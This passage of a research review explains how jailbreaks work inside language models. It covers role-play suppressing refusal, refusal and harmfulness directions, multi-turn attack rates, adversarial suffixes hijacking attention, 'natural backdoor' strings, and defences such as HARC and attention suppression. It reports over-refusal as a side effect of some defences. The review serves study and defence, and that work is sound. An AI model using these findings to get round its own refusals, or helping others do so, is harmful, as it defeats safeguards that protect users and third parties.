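The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But a 60% reduction from the original range would still leave harmful answers in about 26% to 35% of cases, many times the rate without a jailbreak. The researchers chose these settings by comparing many on the same measures, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new tests. None of the four capability tests measured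 over-refusal.

These were open-weight models without reasoning, and simulated users may behave differently from real ones. The result is still better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers made the jailbreak prompt less effective by changing only the activations.

### What role-play changes inside the model

A role might stop a model from representing a request as harmful, or it might stop the model from refusing even though it still represents the harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared these possibilities in four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They put 920 harmful requests into four role-play settings, such as military intelligence and a security exercise, but left the requests plainly visible. They also paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The models refused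 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, but at most 10.4% with it.

The researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They did this for plain requests, which gave a difference r, and for role-play, which gave a difference δ. They then compared the two:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests is as strong in its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means no difference remains in that direction.

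On one of the two sets of requests, when role-play had removed the refusal, ρ was still between 0.75 and 0.80 in the later layers at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that mark the start of the reply. When the model still refused, ρ at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. Role-play apparently left the model's representation of harm largely intact but weakened its effect at the start of the reply. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, safety training had also changed models most at that point.

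For the Llama and Qwen models, role-play was not the only difference between the conditions, because the plain requests came with a short system message that the role-play requests did not have. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the activations at the start of the reply. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. Removing the original difference from plain requests stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. They calculated these differences from the same requests they tested, so we can't tell from these figures how well the edits would work on new ones.

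In a later experiment with new requests, the researchers reversed the average change that the fictional or professional scenario had produced. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit therefore made these two models more likely to refuse requests in general, not just harmful ones.

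The persona added less to harmful compliance than the other parts of the role-play. The researchers separated it from the scenario and from the instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. The persona's effect might have been larger if the other two parts had left more room for an increase, but the increases without it show that a named character was not necessary. This is consistent with the persona selection model if a scenario also implies who is speaking, but the effect of a character is then hard to separate from that of any other context.

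In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of the scenario depended heavily on three attention heads, units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. They suspected that the heads distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it. But swapping the heads' outputs between differently worded requests for analysis also changed the replies, so the heads may also respond to wording.

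### Can example dialogues strengthen a protective role?

If a role can weaken refusal, a system prompt that assigns a safe role might strengthen it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared a prompt describing the model as a safe assistant with one describing safe answers as its task. They also tried adding three example dialogues, which contained either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. These are the shares of safe replies under six kinds of jailbreak, as judged by another model:

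| Model | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
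| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

The role prompt and the task prompt each made safe replies much more common on their own. Without either prompt, the models replied safely between 52.0% and 86.5% of the time. Adding examples to the role prompt sometimes raised the rate of safe replies further, by up to 4.5 points, but adding them to the task prompt lowered it by as much as 21.2 points.

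Wang and colleagues conclude that examples make role prompts safer and task prompts less safe. Their evidence that examples help role prompts is weak. They report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for role prompts, but these averages leave out Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which they include in the averages for task prompts. Over all five rows of the table, ordinary examples raise the role prompt's average safety score across four sets of requests by 0.1 points, and examples of refusals lower it by 0.9. Taken together, examples slightly reduce safety even with the role prompt, though much less than with the task prompt, where the losses are 6.6 and 8.7 points.

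The researchers suggest that safe examples add evidence that the model is playing a safe assistant when the system prompt gives it that role, in line with the Bayesian account, but distract it when the prompt gives it a task. They did not measure attention to test this. The same examples follow both system prompts, so the added length alone cannot explain the difference. With either prompt, refusals should be evidence that the model is playing a character that refuses, but with the task prompt they reduced safety in four of the five rows. Developers would need to test examples like these on their own model before relying on them.

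### One message compared with several

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-message attacks with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. It tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might have. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

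Part of this difference could come from having more chances. The last column below is not from Cisco. It shows the success rate we would expect if every multi-turn attack were simply five independent tries at the single-turn rate:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63.2% |
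| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 74.6% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 87.5% |

Repetition alone would give almost exactly the observed rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning. GPT-5.4 did worse than repetition would predict, and Grok with reasoning did much better. Repetition also cannot explain why all three Amazon models were safer in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones.

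The number five is only for illustration. Cisco's data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation, but the success rate is a share of attacks, not conversations, so each attack may have involved fewer or more than five tries. Real tries are also not independent, because a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks came from different collections, and Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal.

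Attack success rates varied much more between models than between methods of attack. Role-play was the most successful of the five multi-turn strategies, at 29.89% across all models, and gradual escalation was the least, at 20.04%. Within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points apart. Turning on reasoning mode alone roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, whereas reasoning made Qwen3-8B less safe in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. How a developer trains and configures a model evidently matters more than whether the attacker uses a role.

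### Persona drift or repeated attempts?

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, points out that a higher success rate can come from better prompts, a better way of choosing the next move, or just a larger search budget. Comparing complete attacks does not separate these causes.

*MultiBreak* (2026) makes a closer comparison by allowing one attempt at each harmful aim, either in a single message or in a conversation. Conversations succeeded more often, and success rose with the number of turns. Some messages that looked harmless alone became part of a successful jailbreak, so repeating complete attacks cannot fully explain why conversations work better. But the single messages came from a separate automated method, so the conversations may also have succeeded more often because their prompts were better.

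Slow persona drift does not convincingly explain the whole gap either. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, a model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message, and nobody has published such measurements for the closed models Cisco tested. If drift were the main cause, we might also expect gradual escalation to work best, but it worked worst in Cisco's tests. A conversation can help an attacker without changing the persona, for example by letting them split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

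A cleaner test would compare conversations that continue with ones that researchers clear after every reply, using the same requests and the same number of replies in both. Any difference between the two would be the effect of the earlier dialogue. In an open-weight model, the researchers could then cap activations along the Assistant Axis and see how much of that difference disappears.

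## What happens inside the model when a jailbreak works?

Chowdhury and colleagues found that when role-play stopped a model from refusing, the model still represented the request as harmful. If other jailbreaks work the same way, their wording doesn't need to disguise the request. Researchers test this by finding directions in activation space that correspond to harmfulness and to refusal, then measuring how each jailbreak changes the model's activations along them.

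### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers usually find such a direction in the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting one average activation from another. Both averages come from the same layer and token position:

v = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Researchers usually scale v to length 1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 prompts of each kind, though some studies use only 32.

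A direction found in this way reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts were also longer, v would partly track length. Even a direction that separates the two sets perfectly might have no influence on the reply. Researchers therefore test the direction by adding it to the activations, as in steering, or by removing it:

adding: h ← h + αv

removing: h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v

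Here α is the strength of the change, and ⟨h, v⟩ is again the position of the activation h along v. Removing v sets this position to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If adding v makes the model refuse harmless requests, v is enough to cause a refusal. If removing v makes the model answer harmful requests, its refusals depended on v.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested a refusal direction taken from the last token before the reply. According to Chua and colleagues, removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

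### More than one refusal direction

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, of questions too incomplete to answer, and of questions that assumed the model had a body. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

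Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. At the reported strength, it refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should decline and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The content of the refusals did vary by direction. Directions from questions about having a body made the model stress that it was not human, while some others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

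Removing the directions gave different results. On a shared set of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, removing a direction calculated from one kind of refusal made the model comply with at most 14.1% of them. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together raised this to 81.1%. On Llama 3 8B, the corresponding rates were 14.1% to 39.1% for the single-kind directions and 69.5% for the combined one. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core and also have features of their own.

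These figures are hard to reconcile with a single refusal direction. The direction most similar to the one Arditi and colleagues found made Gemma comply with only 1.8% of the prompts. Yet Joad and colleagues also write that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse, which their own table does not show. It is therefore unclear how much a model's refusal depends on any one direction, and a jailbreak that suppresses one refusal direction may leave other parts of the mechanism active.

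### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

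They compared two token positions. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark where the reply begins. The last token of the request and the last token of the template can both carry information about the whole request, since attention draws on everything earlier. When the researchers left out the template tokens after the request, the models refused fewer harmful requests:

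| Model | With the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Refusal therefore depends partly on tokens that are the same for every request. But a prompt without these tokens is unlike anything in safety training, which might explain some of the drop.

Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence in the model's activations, which they measured at the last token of the request and at the last template token. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the harmful requests that the model had answered and the harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, the harmful ones were closer to the harmful average and the harmless ones to the harmless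 average. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, so requests were grouped by whether the model refused them.

The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

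Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which they would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, rather than just making words of refusal more likely.

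The distinction supports Xue and colleagues' account of refusal cues. If a model refuses a harmless request while representing it as harmless, some surface feature must have led to the refusal without affecting the representation of harm.

Jailbreaks also differ in which signal they lower. Adversarial suffixes and fixed jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal so far that the model represented the request as harmless. Earlier studies had found that successful jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts at the last token of the chat template, and some took this to mean that the model had mistaken them for harmless. Zhao and colleagues point out that the resemblance may only reflect that the model accepts both.

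### Recognising harm too late

Chua and colleagues measured both directions for three kinds of jailbreak: a persona framing, an automated rewording of the request, and a request hidden in a programming task. They also looked for signs of harmfulness and refusal in the model's activations as it wrote the reply. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks had these effects:

| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
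|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rewording | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona framing result agrees with the role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues. The rewording result is more puzzling because the model answered even though the refusal direction was active. This contradicts the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply. Perhaps the direction captures only part of what decides a refusal, as the 11 directions found by Joad and colleagues would suggest.

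The researchers found the directions for the reply by averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. For harmfulness, they subtracted the average for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones, and for refusal, they subtracted the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals. Under the persona and rewording attacks, both signals became about as strong as in other harmful replies. Chua and colleagues argue that this recovery comes too late to change an answer that has already begun. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2's outputs, since the model usually continued a harmful answer once someone had supplied its beginning. However, the table compares the signals at the token where they peaked for each attack, so the recovery would look weaker at a typical token.

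If a model represents harm without refusing, training might connect the two. HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, adds this penalty for every harmful training prompt:

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the template. For harmful prompts, the penalty disappears only when both reach the target m. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either. It applies the same penalties to the reply, so that harm the model represents only while writing can still lead to a refusal. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

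Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The first four rows show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the models refused harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Ordinary training | HARC | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Ordinary training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewording | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
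| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested story | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Request hidden in code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC helped least against requests hidden in code, as we would expect if it works by strengthening signals already present. After training, both models still represented these requests much like harmless ones. Against automated rewording, ordinary training worked about as well as HARC. HARC's clearest advantage is that the models refused fewer harmless prompts after training than before. Another method, RepBend, had a lower average attack success rate on both models but made Llama refuse 88% of the harmless prompts and Qwen refuse all of them.

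On Llama 3.1 70B, HARC reduced the success rate of the first three attacks to below 1%, and that of requests hidden in code from 68.8% to 24.2%. The researchers did not test HARC against attackers who know about it. They also found that fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples could undo the defence, which matters for models whose parameters are public.

### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

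The three attacks in the HARC study affected the two directions differently. But in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found signs of a common mechanism across a wider range of jailbreaks. They tested 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they subtracted the average activation on the plain requests from the average on the same requests with the jailbreak added. Most of the resulting jailbreak vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 with one another.

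They then subtracted one of these vectors while the model processed prompts that had previously jailbroken it. On average, only 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. A vector derived from one type of jailbreak also stopped other types, and even the one from adversarial suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. When they added the vectors while the models processed plain harmful requests, the models answered 27% to 93% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

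These interventions show that the vectors affect refusal, but they don't prove that the jailbreaks work in the same way. A vector that makes the model more or less likely to refuse any request would pass both tests, even if the jailbreaks worked differently.

Ball and colleagues suspected that successful jailbreaks all weaken the model's representation of harm. Most of them reduced the similarity between the model's activations at the end of the request and a harmfulness vector, but the size of the reduction didn't match how often they worked. On Qwen1.5 14B, a prompt telling the model to play an evil confidant succeeded 97% of the time with relatively little reduction. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. They also measured harmfulness mainly at a template token, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, the activation mostly reflects refusal. Averaging over all tokens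 instead gave similar results, though the reductions were smaller on three of the four models.

Kirch, Field and Casper, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts on Gemma 7B, using 300 harmful requests and 35 methods. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. A linear probe was right 93% of the time and a nonlinear one 87%. But when they tested the probes on a method left out of the training data, average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the nonlinear one, where guessing would score 50%.

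The fall in accuracy could have another cause. The most successful method worked 83% of the time and the median method only 4%, so a probe could predict success well just by identifying the method. It would then have little basis for predicting whether a new method would work, even if all the methods worked in the same way inside the model.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the model's activations. Without any change, the jailbreaks succeeded 17% of the time. Changes guided by the nonlinear probe could raise this to 74% or lower it to 6%, while those guided by the linear probe could only raise it to 26% or lower it to 12%. The linear probe was better at predicting success but worse at controlling it, and the researchers take this as evidence that the features responsible are nonlinear. However, the nonlinear method adjusted its change in 34 steps, while the linear one added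 a fixed vector, so the nonlinear method may simply have been a stronger intervention. These results come from one model and one choice of layer for the probes.

The two studies can both be right if different jailbreaks start differently but share a late step inside the model. Ball and colleagues tested what stops a jailbreak, and changing that shared step could be enough. Kirch and colleagues tested what in the prompt predicts success, which may differ from one type of jailbreak to another. A defence aimed at the shared step could then work against many attacks, but it would not explain why a particular wording worked.

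### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tries to explain each jailbreak separately. Its method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for the smallest change to the model's activations on the jailbreak that makes the model refuse.

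The changes follow directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. These vectors are called features, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. For a feature v of length 1, LOCA makes this change at one token:

h_jailbreak ← h_jailbreak + ⟨h_original − h_jailbreak, v⟩v

LOCA changes the jailbreak's activation at one token so that it has the same position along a feature's direction, v, as the activation from the original request. To choose the token and feature, LOCA estimates how much closer each possible change would bring the model's prediction for the first token of the reply to its prediction for the original request. It makes the change with the largest estimated effect, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

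LOCA needed six to eight changes on average to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse, about nine for Gemma 3 27B, ten for Qwen3 8B and twelve for Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods often failed even after twenty. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request, while in the middle layers it shifted towards template tokens and punctuation. This fits the idea that the model first identifies what the request contains and then gathers the result near the end of the prompt.

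In Kumar and Ahuja's main example, a prompt told Llama that it was in developer mode and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore the refusal. One strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code. They conclude that the prompt suppressed a refusal feature and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

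This comes close to showing the kind of association the hypothesis predicts, because a phrase about developers apparently evoked a setting in which the model normally helps. But it is a single case, and the explanation depends on labels that people gave to the features. At layer 3, it took five changes to make the model refuse, and they were harder to interpret. One of the features had no clear meaning, and the last change made the model refuse even though it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

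LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches that of the original refusal. This test can be wrong because about 10% of Llama's successful jailbreaks began with the same word as the refusal. In one example from a different model, the reply opened by declining and then answered the request. When the researchers judged complete replies for 50 of Llama's jailbreaks, LOCA still stopped more of them than the other methods did.

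LOCA's changes may not explain why a jailbreak works. The method matches each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request, and random matching worked as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the original request carry similar information about safety. If so, the changes may restore a general signal of harm without undoing what the jailbreak's wording did. A change can also make the model refuse without reversing the cause of the jailbreak.

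### What the model had learned before safety training

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what safety training adds. They trained simple classifiers to tell malicious requests from normal ones, using only the activation at the last token. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate after the first few layers, and about as accurate on base models as on chat models. The researchers concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

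They then translated activations from the middle layers into tokens, as if each were the output of the last layer. In chat models, normal requests produced positive words, and malicious ones produced negative words or the beginnings of a refusal. In the base model they used for comparison, both kinds of request produced neutral words such as "answer". According to Zhou and colleagues, safety training connects a concept that the model already has to a negative reaction, which the later layers turn into a refusal. Jailbreaks leave the early concept intact but disturb its connection to the negative reaction.

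The claim about pretraining needs some caution because the classifiers may have picked up differences in subject or style. The malicious requests came from published benchmarks, while the normal ones came from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers argue against this explanation because the classifiers performed near chance before the first layer. But at that point, the activation at the last token contains no information about the rest of the request, so the classifiers could not have detected even an obvious difference in style.

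Their evidence that the concept survives a jailbreak is weaker still. The classifiers distinguished jailbreaks, plain malicious requests and normal requests with nearly perfect accuracy. But jailbreak prompts often look unusual, and the classifiers may have relied on that, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model represents these prompts as harmful. The concept also doesn't always survive. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Chua and colleagues, persuasive or automated rewording sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal.

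Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the concept of harm is separate from its connection to refusal, because training can weaken the connection without removing the concept. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with answers. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of those requests hardly changed.

The connection may also predate safety training. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse to a substantial degree and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Post-training may therefore strengthen an association that pretraining created, perhaps from text in which people decline to help with something dangerous.

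Comparing a base model with its chat version can show whether an association was present before post-training, but not which texts produced it. Examining a feature doesn't show which texts produced it either. A feature that responds to requests for code might come from programming forums in the pretraining data, from the many coding questions developers use in post-training, or from both. Its label describes the text that activates it, and different training data could have produced much the same feature. To find out where an association came from, researchers would have to change the training data and retrain the model.

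## Do strings that mean nothing to a reader work in the same way?

An adversarial suffix is hard to explain as a learned association. It is a run of word fragments and stray punctuation that doesn't seem to belong to any kind of text, unlike a request for a story, which resembles the way many stories are introduced. Training data is therefore unlikely to have linked the suffix to harmful instructions. The fragments may still carry associations that a reader cannot see. If they don't, suffixes may exploit accidents in one model's parameters, and learned associations would explain only the jailbreaks that people can read.

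Researchers were finding such strings before chat assistants were common. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues published an automated search for token sequences that make a language model produce a chosen output (recounted in Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*). These became known as universal triggers because one sequence could work on many inputs. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the search to models trained to refuse, to find strings that make a model likely to begin its reply with agreement. Some of these strings also worked on models not used in the search, including GPT-3.5.

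The same puzzle arose earlier with image classifiers, because a tiny change to a picture can make several different models misclassify it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that different models tend to learn similar fragile features from their data. The alternative is that each change exploits a flaw in a particular model. Papers on suffixes often call these two possibilities "features" and "bugs".

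### How a suffix displaces the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied what suffixes do inside Gemma 2 2B. They generated 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

They concentrated on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. At each layer, attention adds a vector to the activation at the last of these tokens, and this vector is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. The researchers defined the dominance of a stretch of text T as

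D(T) = ⟨Σᵢ yᵢ, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

Here yᵢ is the contribution of token i, the sum runs over the tokens in T, and Y is the total from all tokens. The scores for all parts of a prompt add up to 1. If the suffix scores 0.8 and the request 0.1, most of what attention brings in at that layer comes from the suffix.

For comparison, the researchers added other endings to 30 harmful requests, such as random words, an irrelevant fact, a formatting instruction, or a manually written instruction to agree and cooperate. In the upper half of the layers, the adversarial suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any of these, and the request contributed far less. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

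To test whether this matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the opening words of the reply stopped them only occasionally. The jailbreaks in the first test might have failed just because the model no longer began with agreement, so the researchers supplied an agreeable opening and repeated that test. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

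They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attempts, each with one failed and one successful attempt at the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one, most of the failed attempts succeeded. This shows that the decisive step happens at those tokens, but it is weaker evidence about the suffix itself, because the copied outputs contain contributions from the whole prompt.

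Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant. This relationship was strongest at layer 20, where the rank correlation across 350 suffixes was 0.55. The trend remained when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of a successful jailbreak.

If dominance causes these jailbreaks, weakening it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens that had the highest attention scores, and reduced them to a tenth of their size. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a test of knowledge:

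| Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The method needs no training and works without identifying which part of a message is the suffix. However, the searches that produced these suffixes ran without the suppression, and a search that accounted for it might find suffixes that still work.

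Suffixes seem to act at the same point as role-play did in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. They seem to do so in a different way, though, because even the handwritten jailbreak in Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison did not dominate attention as the suffixes did. This shared last step is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since anything that prevents a refusal has to change whatever produces refusals.

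Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes but not what it contributes. The answers are still about the request, so the model must be using the request while it writes, even if the suffix has displaced the request at the point where a refusal would begin. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave it to future work to find which directions in activation space the suffix strengthens. The suffix may supply a signal that normally comes from harmless requests, in which case it would also work through a learned association.

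### Unreadable strings can carry meaning

A string can be unreadable to people and still carry meaning for a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for noisy strings that models can translate back into ordinary sentences. When models answered questions using these strings instead of the original text, they kept 82.0% of their accuracy on one dataset and 61.6% on another. Models fine-tuned on unnatural versions of instruction data did about as well as those fine-tuned on the natural versions.

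This is good evidence that models can extract meaning without normal grammar. It is less impressive that the strings work across many models, because the researchers selected them by how well several models could translate them. They also searched for strings that preserve a sentence's content, whereas a jailbreak suffix only has to make the model likely to agree and may not preserve any content.

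*Between the Bars* concludes that jailbreak strings are bugs that induce features. The strings were very unlike normal text but similar in meaning to the outputs they produced. They were much harder for the model to predict than baseline strings made by replacing each token with its nearest neighbour in meaning, and a simple clustering method could largely separate the two groups by their activations. Adding the average difference in activations to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers, and subtracting it made answers safer.

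If the original strings jailbreak the model and the near-copies do not, the activations could cluster by the reply the model is about to write rather than by how strange the strings are. The resemblance between strings and outputs can be explained by the search, which favours tokens that make a certain text more probable and so tends to pick words related to that text. But these words make the text more probable only if they keep their associations when surrounded by nonsense. Some strings may therefore rely on what the model has learned about individual words, even though the whole string resembles no kind of text.

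Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Unseen*, go further and argue that suffixes may themselves be features that can dominate a model's behaviour.

### Do "natural backdoors" come from training?

In the work described so far, the prompt still contained the harmful request. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) removed the request and searched for 100-token strings that would by themselves make a model begin a particular harmful answer. They call such strings natural backdoors, meaning that they trigger unsafe output although nobody planted them.

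The tests covered 50 target openings on each of four open-weight models. The search succeeded for 52% of the targets on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama 2 7B, 64% on Qwen2.5 7B and 90% on Mistral 7B. A reply counted as a success if a judge model gave it full marks for both harmfulness and relevance to the target. But the judge scored replies throughout each search, which could involve up to 100,000 evaluations, and only the best one counted. These figures therefore show that a search can find such strings, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone would come across one.

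Searching without a request was also much harder. Rando and Vaiter cite earlier work in which a similar search, given the request and a well-designed readable prompt, reached 100% on the same dataset with far fewer evaluations. Meaningful text evidently accounts for much of the success when it is present, as we would expect if models rely on learned associations. But part of the advantage must come from including the request, since the string then does not have to determine the subject of the answer.

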